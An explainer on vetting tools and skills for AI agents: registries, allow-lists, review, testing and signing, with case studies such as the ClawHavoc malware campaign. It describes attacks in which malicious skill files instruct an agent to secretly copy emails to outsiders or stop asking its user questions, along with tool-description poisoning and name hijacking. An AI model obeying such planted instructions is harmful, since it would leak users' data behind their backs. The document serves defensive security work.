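# Onboarding gates for tools and skills in AI agents: registration, probation and allow-listing

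## What agents install, and why platforms restrict it

An onboarding gate is the set of checks that a new capability must pass before an AI agent may use it. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages, as well as writing text. The host program, which is the software around the model, carries out those actions and returns the results to the model. A capability is anything added to let the agent do more, such as access to a company's calendar or a procedure for reviewing code. Adding one can take less than a minute, and many public catalogues list capabilities without screening them.

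On its own, a model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs (for example, a file-reading tool and a file path). The host program runs the tool and adds the output to the model's context, the accumulated text the model uses to determine its next step. Some tools are built into the host program. Others come from a tool server, a separate local or remote program that usually offers them to the agent over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a public standard for connecting agents to tools.

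A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, opens with a manifest. This structured section lists the skill's name, the phrases that should trigger it and sometimes the permissions it needs. The rest of the file contains instructions in ordinary prose, and the folder may also hold scripts and reference files. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent Claude Code in October 2025, and OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI support the same kind of folder. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from tool servers by where the code runs. A tool server's code runs on a machine that someone else administers, whereas a skill's scripts run on the user's computer with the user's privileges. If the user installs a tool server locally, its code runs on the user's computer too.

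### From search to first action

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) illustrates the format with a small skill called code-review. To install such a skill, a developer first finds it in a registry, a catalogue of capabilities that people or agents can install. Two large registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, compile their listings from public GitHub repositories, and neither requires a security review. The developer then copies the skill's folder to the place where the host program looks for skills. From then on, the host program loads the manifest into the model's context, so that the model can identify when the skill applies, and leaves the rest of the skill on disk.

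Some days later the developer types "review code". The phrase matches a trigger in the manifest, so the host program loads the full instructions, which are to read all the source files in the directory, run the bundled script on each, and write a report. The skill first acts when the model writes a tool call to open the first file. Soon after, the model calls the shell, the computer's command line, to run the script. The operating system executes it as if the developer had typed the command.

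Loading in stages keeps the context small even when an agent has thousands of skills. It also separates the decision to trust a skill from its use. The developer made that decision once, when copying the skill, perhaps based only on a name and a short description. The agent used the instructions and script later, when nobody was looking at them. The example's manifest lists two permissions, reading files and running shell commands, but the list restricts the skill only if the host program enforces it, and not all host programs do.

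### Text that instructs, access already granted

A skill's documentation joins the agent's instructions, so it can cause harm without a person acting on it, unlike the documentation in an ordinary software package. Liu, Chen and colleagues labelled 632 harmful elements in the malicious skills they had confirmed, and found 84.2% in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code. Written instructions can be enough for an attack. One email skill directed the agent to blind-copy an outside address on messages to several recipients and to keep quiet about it. Another barred the agent from using the tool it uses to ask its user questions. Tool servers have a version of the same problem, because the model also reads the description of every tool they offer. An early survey that Liu, Wang and colleagues cite found "tool poisoning", the planting of instructions in those descriptions, in 5.5% of MCP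 servers.

The other half of the problem is that a newly installed skill can use whatever access the agent already has, without requesting its own. According to the security company Snyk, a personal agent has access to the shell and file system, credentials in configuration files, the ability to send email and chat messages, and memory that lasts between sessions. An attacker who gets a skill installed therefore doesn't need to break in. The malicious skills in the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues reflect this, since only 7.6% of them did any reconnaissance, the searching of a system that normally precedes a theft.

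Asking the user for consent does not fix this by itself. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL, a security firm's threat lab, showed that a skill for making GIFs could fetch and run ransomware after a single approval. The user had agreed to an image tool, but the approval also let the skill read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. Liu, Wang and colleagues call this mismatch the consent gap. Narrowing it requires tying each approval to stated permissions that the host program enforces.

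### What a gate is meant to stop

The most obvious threat is a malicious publisher. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills, and a single actor was behind 85 of them. Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand but used the same template, with 26 identical lines. The shared lines included an assurance that the user's credentials would never leave the machine, yet the installation steps fetched and ran code from a remote server. Because the skills were so similar, a registry could easily catch the whole batch by comparing new submissions with one another.

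A careless publisher can do damage without meaning to. Their skill may request far more file access than it needs, or name a software dependency without fixing the version, so that every installation pulls in the newest one. A reviewer who searches for malice will find none, but someone who later gains control of the dependency can use it to attack systems that install the skill.

Look-alike skills exploit the user's trust in a name. On ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, the security company Koi (2026) found 29 skills whose names were variants of the registry's own command-line program. Others copy the contents as well as the name. One skill for making presentations matched 98.3% of a legitimate original's text, but three added lines made it upload the user's files. In late 2026 the security firm AIR Security described a campaign it named TrojanPony, in which copies of popular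 skills installed a credential stealer on Windows. The copies kept all their original functions, so a user could not tell whether one was safe by checking that it worked. According to IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, AIR Security counted 487 affected repositories by 26 November.

A capability can be safe when it is approved and become malicious later. An intruder may take over the publisher's account or hijack the repository, then release a hostile version. Attackers can also plan the change from the start. In a campaign that TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covered in August 2026, they cloned existing skills and added the credential-stealing code only later. Even a good check at installation cannot catch these attacks, because the malicious code has not been added yet.

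### How common bad skills are

Discussion of the subject centers on two figures, 26.1% and 0.16%, from overlapping teams that studied the same two registries a month apart.

Liu, Wang and colleagues crawled skills.rest and skillsmp.com in December 2025 and collected 42,447 skills. They dropped 7,353 whose repositories had disappeared, along with duplicates, near-empty files and non-English skills, which left 31,132. Their scanner, SkillScan, combines fixed rules with language-model classifiers and checks for 14 patterns in four groups: prompt injection (text that manipulates the agent), data exfiltration (sending sensitive data out), privilege escalation (gaining access beyond the stated purpose) and supply-chain risks such as unsafe dependencies. It flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of the 31,132. Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of being flagged as text-only skills. When compared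 with hand-assigned labels, about 13% of the scanner's flags were wrong, and it missed about 17% of vulnerable skills.

In January 2026 Liu, Chen and colleagues found 98,380 skills on the same registries and investigated which of them attack their users. A first screen, again with 14 patterns, flagged 4,287 skills. The team ran each flagged skill for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container that held fake passwords and keys, and logged its network traffic and file access. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools whose normal functions look suspicious, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

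The figures differ by a factor of about 160, mostly because the teams counted different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate malice, negligence and patterns that are merely risky, and they state that their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. Even a dependency without a fixed version counts. The January team screened only for behaviour known from documented attacks, and flagged 4.4% of skills. It then ran the flagged skills and could confirm malice in only 3.7% of them. Running them helped because a script that reads an access key from the computer's settings may be doing routine configuration or preparing a theft, and the code often looks the same until the key is sent somewhere. The December paper also reports that 5.2% of skills show severe patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent", a phrase that now looks too strong given how few suspects the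 January team could confirm as malicious.

The 0.16% is a minimum, however, and the true rate may be much higher. When the team re-examined 413 of the suspects it had not confirmed, 1.9% were attacks that need several sessions to complete. If that share held across all the unconfirmed suspects, there would be about 80 more malicious skills and the rate would be near 0.24%. A further 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds, and the paper does not establish what the code behind them would have done. If all such code among the unconfirmed suspects were hostile, and the sample were representative, the rate would be a little over 4%. The team also never ran the 94,093 skills that passed its screen, and both crawls missed anything the registries or GitHub had already taken down.

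For someone designing a gate, the 26.1% roughly measures the workload, meaning the share of skills that would need a fix, a tighter permission or a second look. The 0.16% is closer to the chance that a skill picked at random from those registries is a proven attack. Neither figure is the chance that a given user is attacked, which depends on what people install.

Later counts also vary widely. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) separated openly offensive security tools from skills that conceal their purpose, and found 82 of the latter among 134,934 skills from three registries, about 0.06%. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or 1.9%. The antivirus company ESET classed over 3,000 of nearly 900,000 skills as malicious and more than 25,000 as suspicious, according to Help Net Security's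 *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). Between March and May 2026, ESET's malicious count rose fivefold while the number of skills it scanned rose fifteenfold, so the malicious share fell. The counts depend as much on which skills are scanned as on how "malicious" is defined. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) uses 35,878 submitted skills, which may not resemble those in any registry.

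### ClawHavoc

For a few days in early 2026, attackers concentrated on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers, where it can execute shell commands, change files and use the network. It became popular very quickly, under three successive names. Anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub.

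Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the response team of a Chinese antivirus company, dates the first malicious upload to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. By 3 February, the project's maintainers had begun removing the skills by hand.

Most of the skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers or office integrations, with long, professional documentation. A prerequisites section told the user to first install a helper program, which was malware. On macOS it was Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. Because the malware was outside the skill, a scan of the skill's own files would have found only a document containing a link or a command. Reviewers therefore have to treat anything the documentation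 tells people to install as part of the skill.

Published totals for the campaign range from 341 to 1,184, mostly because the counting methods differ. Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at one point in time and found 341 malicious, 335 of which it assigned to the main campaign. By 16 February, when the registry held over 10,700 skills, Koi had counted 824. Antiy CERT searched the registry's historical repository up to 5 February, including removed packages, and counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, two of which supplied nine-tenths of the total. Antiy does not explain whether it counts successive versions of one skill separately, so its figure cannot be divided by Koi's 2,857 to give a percentage.

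Koi and Antiy both sell security products and promote them in the same reports, so their wording calls for some caution. The existence of the attack is less in doubt, because Koi listed all 341 skills by name and Antiy broke its total down by account. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), from the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, also reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills at the time. Koi's first count was 12% of the registry, about 75 times the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues had measured elsewhere in January. An average from a quiet month is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a registry under attack. The problem continued after the clean-up, and in November the security company Acronis said it had identified more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026).

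### The stages of a gate

A complete gate takes a capability through six stages, in this order:

1. Someone with the authority to add capabilities registers it, which puts its name, publisher, version and requested permissions on record.
2. Reviewers scan and test that version before release, and a signature lets others verify who published it and that nobody has altered it since.
3. An administrator enters the approved version on an allow-list, and the host program refuses everything that is not on the list.
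4. The administrator assigns a trust level, which fixes what the capability may do and when a person must approve an action.
5. The capability goes through probation, a period of limited and supervised use, before it receives wider permissions.
6. When its content changes, the approval lapses until someone makes a fresh decision, and if it turns out to be harmful the administrator withdraws it.

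## Registration: who may add a capability and what is recorded

Registration gives a capability an identity that the rest of the gate uses. A skill's reviewer needs to know exactly which files to review, and someone investigating a leak six months later needs to know who added the skill and what it was supposed to do. If staff copy folders into place without registering them, the organisation has no reliable way to find this out.

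A publisher first proves their identity by logging in to an account that the registry recognises or by showing that they control an internet domain. Either proof establishes only who controls the account or domain, so a verified publisher can still release malware. If that happens, the registry can remove everything the publisher has uploaded. In ClawHavoc, this would have removed 354 malicious skills in one step.

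Next, the publisher claims a name and submits a manifest. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries that change over time, lists what the manifest should cover: dependencies, permissions, any bundled models, the network addresses the skill contacts and the tools it may use. An ordinary SKILL.md file may omit most of this, in which case whoever registers the skill has to work it out from the instructions and scripts.

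The organisation that will use the capability supplies the other entries. It names an owner, a member of staff who wants the capability and is responsible for its use. The owner states what data the capability will handle. A reviewer, who should not be the owner, then checks the entries, decides which permissions to grant, and signs and dates the decision.

### A record for an invoice skill

Suppose a company wants its accounts agent to read supplier invoices and prepare entries for payment. The company finds a skill from an outside publisher that does this, and registering it produces the record below. The company, the people and the skill are invented.

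| Field | Entry | Who supplied or checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | larkfield.example/invoice-intake, version 2.3.1 | Publisher |
| Publisher | Larkfield Software | Registry, from a key on the larkfield.example domain |
| Content | Hash of the whole folder: SKILL.md, one script, two templates | Registry |
| Source | The company's own copy of the publisher's repository | Administrator |
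| Purpose | Read PDF invoices and draft entries in the accounts system | Owner |
| Owner | R. Lindqvist, accounts payable; deputy T. Amadi | Head of finance |
| Permissions requested | Read all documents, run shell commands, use the network | Publisher's manifest |
| Permissions granted | Read the incoming-invoices folder, run the bundled script, create draft entries | Reviewer |
| Dependencies | One PDF library, at a fixed version | Reviewer |
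| Data handled | Supplier names, amounts and bank details (confidential) | Owner |
| Untrusted input | The invoices themselves, which outsiders write | Reviewer |
| Where data goes | The accounts system and the company's model provider | Reviewer |
| Agents that may use it | The accounts agent only | Owner |
| Review | J. Moreau, application security, 14 September 2026 | Reviewer |
| Decision | Limited use until 14 March 2027, or until the content changes | Administrator |

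The two permission rows differ because Larkfield wrote the skill for many customers and requested enough access to suit all of them. The reviewer read the script, saw that it opens only the files it receives, and narrowed the grant to match. If a supplier hides instructions in an invoice, the agent may produce a wrong draft, but the skill's permissions do not let it send an email or make a payment. That protection holds only if the host program enforces the narrower grant.

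The agent reads each invoice by passing its text to the model. If another company runs the model, that company receives the bank details, even though the skill has no network permission. A hurried reviewer might miss this and write "nowhere" in the entry for where data goes.

The registration records an owner and an end date so that skills don't remain available after they are no longer needed. Larkfield cannot know whether its customer still needs the skill. If Lindqvist leaves, Amadi takes over, and if nobody will take over, the administrator suspends the registration. Without a named owner, an unused skill can remain available for years because nobody has a reason to remove it.

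### Open registration

Under open registration, any account may publish, and users decide what to trust. Identity checks vary widely in strictness. According to *Context Matters* (2026), a security analysis of skill marketplaces, ClawHub and SkillsDirectory identify publishers by their GitHub accounts, while Skills.sh does not authenticate publishers. Skills.sh lists a skill once a user downloads it with the marketplace's command-line tool and usage reporting is on, so a skill can appear there without its author submitting it.

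The official MCP Registry, a public catalogue of tool servers, is also open, but publishers must prove their identity to use a name. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes three ways to do this. A publisher who logs in through GitHub may use only names that begin with their own account, such as io.github.alice/weather-server, or with the account of an organisation they own on GitHub. Without the ownership requirement, any member could publish servers in the organisation's name or overwrite existing ones. The other two methods prove control of a domain. The publisher puts a public key either in the domain's DNS records (the public settings that direct internet traffic) or in a file at a fixed address on its website, then signs the login with the matching private key. The registry checks the signature against the published key. Whoever controls example.com can use names that begin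 with com.example.

The registry holds descriptions of tool servers, while the code is usually stored in a package registry such as npm. A second check links each description to its package. For npm packages, the Model Context Protocol instructions require the package's metadata to contain the same server name as the registry entry. Only someone who controls the package can add that name, so people cannot register someone else's package as their own.

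These checks work only if the registry rejects a publication when proof is missing. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) lists a flaw in the ownership check for one package type. When an outside service was too overloaded to respond, the registry skipped the check and accepted the publication. Its checks for other package types treated a missing response as a failure, as all of them should. Another advisory concerned login tokens that worked on more than one copy of the registry software, so a compromised copy could gain publishing rights on another. Making each token valid for only one registry fixes this.

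A server can pass a correct name check and still be unsafe. Under Model Context Protocol's *moderation policy*, the registry removes malware, spam and servers that do not function, but keeps servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities. It leaves stricter selection to other registries that draw on its listings. The registry is still in preview, and its maintainers warn that they may reset its data. An organisation can use the registry to find candidate servers and confirm who publishes them, but needs its own registry to record which ones its agents may use.

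### Administrator-controlled registration

Narajala, Huang and Habler (2025) proposed a registry of that second kind in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*. They define tool squatting as registering or describing a tool deceptively to mislead agents or exploit the way they find tools. Their design follows the zero-trust principle, so the system trusts no agent or tool by default and verifies every request. Only an administrator can add tools or agents.

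The design has five services, which keep records of tools, keep records of agents, decide which agents may use which tools, issue credentials, and log everything. Suppose an agent wants to use a text summariser. It first proves its identity and searches the tool registry, which returns only tools that its policies allow. When it requests access, the access service looks up its role and checks the policy, which might set a daily limit on requests, permitted hours and a minimum trust score for the tool. If the request passes, the credential service issues a temporary key that works only for that tool and that operation. An attacker who steals this key can do little with it, whereas a permanent key stolen from a configuration file works until someone notices the theft and cancels it.

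The trust score is a rating, for example from 0 to 100, that the registry updates as conditions change. Its inputs include how current the tool's version is, known vulnerabilities in the software it depends on, the vendor's record of fixing problems and signs that attackers are exploiting the tool. Narajala and colleagues give a sample summariser a score of 92 but leave the formula to future work. Even with a formula, a new malicious tool built from up-to-date parts could score well, and a legitimate tool with one old library could score badly, because most of the inputs measure upkeep. A low score is a good reason to look at a tool again, but tools with high scores still need review.

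The proposal outlines an implementation but includes no simulated attacks or performance measurements, so its claim to prevent tool squatting rests on the design alone. In one of its two attack scenarios, an insider changes the description on a legitimate tool server. A registry stops this only if the host program compares the description it receives with the one on record. In the other scenario, a rogue administrator registers a malicious server. Central control cannot stop this, and Narajala and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a trustworthy administrator. They mention two-person review as one way to approve tools, and the risk of a rogue administrator is a good reason to require it.

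Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* puts more weight on enforcement. It warns against keeping the registry as a static document, because an agent can then call an unapproved tool directly. It recommends recording each tool's name, approved version, required permissions, data classification, review date and expiry date. The sample record from Narajala and colleagues lacks the last three. AWS also recommends automatically checking the registry against the tools agents are configured to use, and automatically removing tools whose review has expired.

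A tool registry does not necessarily restrict which agents can use a tool. Amazon's gateway, for example, is a single service through which agents reach their tools. When an administrator adds a tool, any agent that can reach the gateway can use it immediately, unless the customer has also set a policy that refuses by default. AWS says this itself and recommends other Amazon products to supply the missing policy. Whichever vendor's products an organisation uses, every tool call has to pass through a policy check.

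Administrator control slows registration because every addition has to wait for a person. If the wait is long, staff may install capabilities on their own machines and leave no record. This approach is workable for a company with a few dozen approved tools, but hardly for a public marketplace with tens of thousands of publishers. A company can shorten the queue by letting staff submit a draft record with the request.

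### How names fail

Look-alike names are the simplest failure. The 29 variants of ClawHub's own command-line program that Koi reported, described earlier, would have been easy to catch at registration. A registry can compare each new name with existing ones, treat look-alike characters as identical, and hold close matches for a person to examine. It can also reserve names that contain its own brand. Verified prefixes help if users see the whole prefix and know the real publisher's domain, since a look-alike domain can pass the same ownership check. Popularity is poor evidence of who published a skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how attackers inflate download counts and ratings so that a malicious skill ranks above the legitimate ones.

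When a publisher abandons or renames an account, the old name may become available, and whoever claims it inherits every link that still points to it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* groups this with account theft as repository hijacking, in which existing users receive the hostile version as a routine update.

*Context Matters* measured how many listed skills were exposed in this way. The team registered test GitHub accounts under abandoned usernames and checked whether the old repository names were available, without creating the repositories. It found 77 skills on Skills.sh that relied on five claimable repositories and 44 on SkillsDirectory that relied on two more. The team then kept the usernames so that nobody else could take them. These numbers are small relative to the marketplaces, but one repository can hold many skills, so an abandoned username can expose the users of every skill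 in it.

A registry can prevent this by never giving a used name to a different publisher. Reserving the name for a fixed period, such as ninety days, only delays the problem. Where the hosting service provides a permanent account number, the registry should also record it with the username, because a new account with the same name will have a different number. A registry that keeps its own copy of each approved version protects existing users even if the original repository changes hands.

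Ownership transfers raise a similar problem without any theft. A maintainer may sell a popular skill or hand it to a volunteer, and the skill keeps its name. In the invoice example, the company approved Larkfield as the publisher as well as the skill's files. If Larkfield sells the skill, the registry should notify the company, require the new publisher to prove their identity, and hold new versions until the owner and reviewer confirm the record.

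None of these protections apply when a host program accepts any repository address as a source, as many do. The download then bypasses the registry, and the "version" may be whatever the repository contains at that moment. A managed host program should accept addresses only from an approved registry. When staff need something from elsewhere, an administrator can copy one fixed revision into the company's registry and complete a record for it. If two approved sources offer a capability with the same name, the host program should refuse the request until an administrator ties the name to one source. Choosing the highest version would let an outsider take over an internal name by publishing a higher version number.

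### When the agent chooses what to install

Some host programs let an agent search a registry and install what it finds, using ordinary tool calls. The model then makes a choice that a person would otherwise make, often based only on names and short descriptions written by the publishers. The format does not ensure that a description matches what the code does, and the model cannot verify this by reading the description. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description alone increased its use by GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B up to tenfold.

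An agent should therefore be able to request a new capability but not approve it. It can search capabilities that have passed review and whose descriptions the reviewer has checked or rewritten. If it finds nothing suitable, it can draft a registration request. The person who decides should see the capability's publisher and the permissions and data requested, as well as the agent's reason for the request.

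Reading more than a skill's description also improves the choice. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate agent searches the skill library before work begins, opens the files of promising candidates and passes on a small selection. In a test of 75 queries on a pool of 79,141 skills, its first choice was correct for 70.7% of queries with GPT-5.5 and 52.0% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 65.3% for SkillRouter, a system trained to select skills. The pool included skills that were easy to confuse, so these figures measure relevance, and resistance to deliberate deception could be lower. Reading whole files also exposes the selecting agent to any hostile instructions inside them, which is another reason to limit the search to reviewed skills.

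Registration can also depend on what the agent has been doing. Google Cloud offers policies written in ordinary sentences and checks them whenever an agent built with its development kit tries to list, load or run a skill. In one example, an administrator forbids loading any skill that can send messages if the conversation already contains text from email, web pages or uploaded documents. If an agent reads a web page and then asks to load an email skill, the policy service finds the web text in the history and refuses, so hostile instructions on the page cannot make the agent use that skill. The accounts agent in the invoice example would face the same restriction after opening its first PDF.

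Google's second example limits a development agent to installing four named software packages. An attacker has altered a skill to always request an extra package, and the policy service blocks the call because that package is not on the list. A program can apply this rule by exact comparison. The first rule is harder to apply because it requires judging which skills "can send messages" and where each part of the conversation came from. The registration record can make that judgement more reliable. If it lists a skill's permission to send messages, the service doesn't have to identify the skill from its prose.

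### Whether self-written skills help

An agent can also write a skill itself, usually to save what it learned from a task. Such a skill has no outside publisher to verify, but it may contain errors or text that an attacker placed in a document the agent read. It also affects later tasks whose users never saw the original one. Whether the practice is worth that risk depends partly on how well the skills work, which varies with how the agent produces them.

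The most negative results come from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 87 tasks with automatic pass-or-fail tests. In one condition, the agent wrote its own skills and then solved the task with only those. Its pass rate was lower than with no skills in all three configurations tested, by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skills selected by people raised pass rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points in the same configurations. An earlier version of the benchmark found an average loss of only 1.3 points for agent-written skills, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field.

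Li and colleagues traced the losses to three causes. The agent sometimes failed to find the skills it had written, diverted effort from the task to writing skills, or followed advice that was wrong but confidently stated. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, also found little benefit. Agents loaded their self-written skills in 97.7% of runs (excluding one model family), but the skills rarely improved accuracy, and the agents used more text and turns.

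In those tests the agent wrote a procedure while attempting the task. Skills drawn from earlier attempts do better. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models attempt half the tasks in a collection, used five models to turn the logs into skills, and tested the original six on the other half. Across five kinds of task, this gave 150 combinations. Skills improved performance in 75% of them and reduced it in 25%. The largest gain was 14.7 points and the largest loss was 5.7. Performance fell in 47% of combinations for simulated household tasks, compared with 13% each for spreadsheets and software repair.

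Huang and colleagues also found that a model's strength at a task does not predict the quality of the skills it writes. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 scored highest without skills but wrote the least useful skills of the five models that wrote them, while the lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the most useful. A gate therefore cannot admit a skill based on the reputation of the model that wrote it.

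*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), which presents a system for creating and managing skills, reports the most favourable result for self-written skills. On tasks that its skills covered, the system's average score rose from 74.92% without skills to 85.24%, compared with 81.17% using skills written by people. In the same study, Claude Code and Codex scored about 75% and 76% with their own skills. One of the system's successful skills included the file format that the test program required, so part of the gain may come from knowledge useful only for that task. The result is still a reason to test self-written skills rather than ban them outright.

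### Evidence before admission

SkillsVote applies such a test by requiring evidence before a lesson can enter the library. After each task, it divides the log into single-goal subtasks. For each subtask, it records how the outcome can be checked, what caused the outcome (the skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment) and what the agent discovered that others could reuse. Only a successful subtask with a reusable discovery can change the library. For example, if the accounts agent finds that the accounts system rejects one supplier's date format, converts the dates and gets the entry accepted, that lesson qualifies. If the entry fails because the accounts system is down, SkillsVote keeps the log for diagnosis but doesn't change the library.

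The system then combines evidence for the same lesson. If the lesson extends something an existing skill covers, the system makes a small edit to that skill. Otherwise, it creates a new skill. It skips the change when the evidence is weak.

Liu, Yang and colleagues tested this with three models on two coding benchmarks, starting from an empty library. Scores rose in all six cases, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. A simpler method that turned completed logs into skills without these checks lowered scores in three of the six. But the gains are small. On the first benchmark, the 0.9-point gain amounts to about four extra successes in 445 runs, and GPT-5.2's score on the 30 hardest tasks fell from 40.7% to 34.0%. The comparison is stronger evidence that the checks help avoid lower scores than that they make agents much better.

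A skill that passes checks on its own can also cause problems when combined with others. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) reports that as an agent adds skills without checks, its performance rises and then falls, partly because skills that are harmless separately give conflicting advice together. It proposes two gates. The first checks the skill's format, compares performance with and without it on tasks held back for testing, and has a language model look for invented or contradictory advice. The second admits only a set of skills that performs well together. Other systems reviewed in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) run automatic tests in an isolated environment, prove that a skill obeys formal rules, or have a person approve it.

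These checks mainly test whether a skill works, and a skill that works can still be unsafe. An agent might complete a task by copying confidential files to a shared folder, and the record of success would then count as evidence for doing so again. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore proposes asking whether a source should be able to influence future tasks at all. In its experiment, an attacker supplied 3 of the 30 task logs from which an agent learned. A preliminary rule that required support from more than one kind of source blocked all 25 candidate skills that lacked it. Without the rule, all 25 entered the library. The result covers one setting, and the rule would be weaker against an attacker who could pose as several independent sources. The gate should therefore count verified contributors and not just separate logs.

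A self-written skill needs the same record as the invoice skill, with the agent and model version as author, a member of staff as owner, and references to the logs behind it. It should receive only the permissions that the reviewer has explicitly granted. *Dynamic Agent Skills* adds a log of every operation on the library, including merging, splitting and deleting skills. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* found that deleting bad skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because other skills derived from them remained. An administrator can use the operation log to trace those derived skills and remove them too.

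## Review before release: scanning, testing and signing

Registration fixes which files a reviewer has to judge. Scanning then gives evidence about whether they are safe, testing on real tasks gives evidence about whether they help the agent, and a digital signature ties the files a user later installs to the ones reviewed. Passing one check doesn't mean a skill would pass the others. For example, a skill with a valid signature can be harmless but useless, or it can help the agent and still steal passwords.

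### NVIDIA's pipeline

The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes more than 300 skills that teach agents to use its products. It documents the process each skill goes through before release, in enough detail for another organisation to copy. According to NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, each stage addresses one question and produces evidence that a reviewer can check without having to trust the author.

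| Stage | Question | Evidence | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Is the skill safe to run? | Scan report | Yes, on high-severity findings |
| Duplicate check | Does the catalogue already have it? | Report on overlap with existing skills | No, it is advisory |
| Live test | Does it improve the agent's output? | Benchmark report with scores and a verdict | Yes |
| Skill card | What does it do, and who owns it? | A reviewed description | Release requires it |
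| Signature | Are these the reviewed files? | Signature file inside the skill's folder | Release requires it |

SkillEvaluator, an open-source program from NVIDIA, runs the first three stages. NVIDIA labels it experimental and offers only best-effort support. The skill card contains much of the same information as the registration record for the invoice skill, including a named owner and known risks, but the publisher fills it in.

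A separate tool, SkillSpector, does the scan. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* lists 64 patterns in 16 categories, among them prompt injection, data exfiltration and dependencies with known vulnerabilities. By default, SkillSpector does static analysis, searching the files for patterns without running anything. This is fast and gives the same result every time. In an optional semantic check, a language model compares the skill's stated purpose with what its code appears to do. For the invented invoice skill, a useful finding would be that Larkfield's manifest requests network access that its script never uses.

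NVIDIA blocks a release on any critical or high-severity finding until the author fixes it or someone formally accepts it. Acceptance is sometimes reasonable. A backup tool, for example, has to read a lot of files. But acceptance is also the easiest way past the scan when a deadline is close, so the written reason should name the person who accepted the finding, who should not be the skill's author.

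### Testing with and without the skill

The live test runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent cannot damage anything real. The agent attempts the same tasks once with the skill and once without it. The model, prompt and grading stay the same, so any consistent difference in the scores comes from the skill. The skill's author supplies the tasks. NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* tells authors to include negative cases, in which the agent should not use the skill. For the invoice skill, a negative case might be a contract that mentions prices but is not a bill.

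NVIDIA tested its skills with Claude Code and Codex and published average results for the catalogue as of 12 August 2026. With the skills installed, correctness rose from 46 to 87 points out of 100. Effectiveness, which measures whether the agent reaches the user's goal by the expected workflow, rose from 39 to 78. These gains are large, but some improvement should be expected because the same specialists wrote the skills and chose the tasks. The average gain ranged from about 2 points for one product to 46 for another. NVIDIA ran most skills only once per task and reports no confidence intervals, so any one skill's score is much less certain than the average.

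Security scores barely moved, from 97 to 98. They measure whether the agent avoided unsafe operations and leaks while doing the tasks. They are useful for checking whether a well-intentioned skill has made the agent less safe, but ordinary tasks may never trigger a malicious skill's harmful behavior.

NVIDIA's pages differ on what a skill must achieve to pass. According to the pipeline overview, a skill that doesn't improve the agent's performance is not ready. On the evaluation page, a skill passes if it meets the standard on every dimension for at least one supported agent, and the measured change in performance is only diagnostic. Under that definition, a skill could pass without adding anything if the agent already did the tasks well. An organisation copying the pipeline should set a minimum improvement, measure it over several attempts, and read the scores for the agent it uses.

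### What a signature proves

To sign a skill, the publisher's software computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key that only the publisher should hold. The user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against the publisher's certificate. If anyone has altered a file, its hash no longer matches and verification fails. NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF Model Signing format, which covers a whole folder. That suits skills, because an edit to a reference file can change an agent's behaviour as much as an edit to a script. NVIDIA has signed its AI models in this format since March 2025 but still describes skill signing as a public experiment.

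A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's key signed exactly these files. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." Verification would succeed even if Larkfield put malware into its invoice skill before signing it, or if a thief signed the skill with Larkfield's stolen key. The signature also does not cover anything outside the folder, such as a program that the skill downloads when it runs. Each new version needs its own review and signature.

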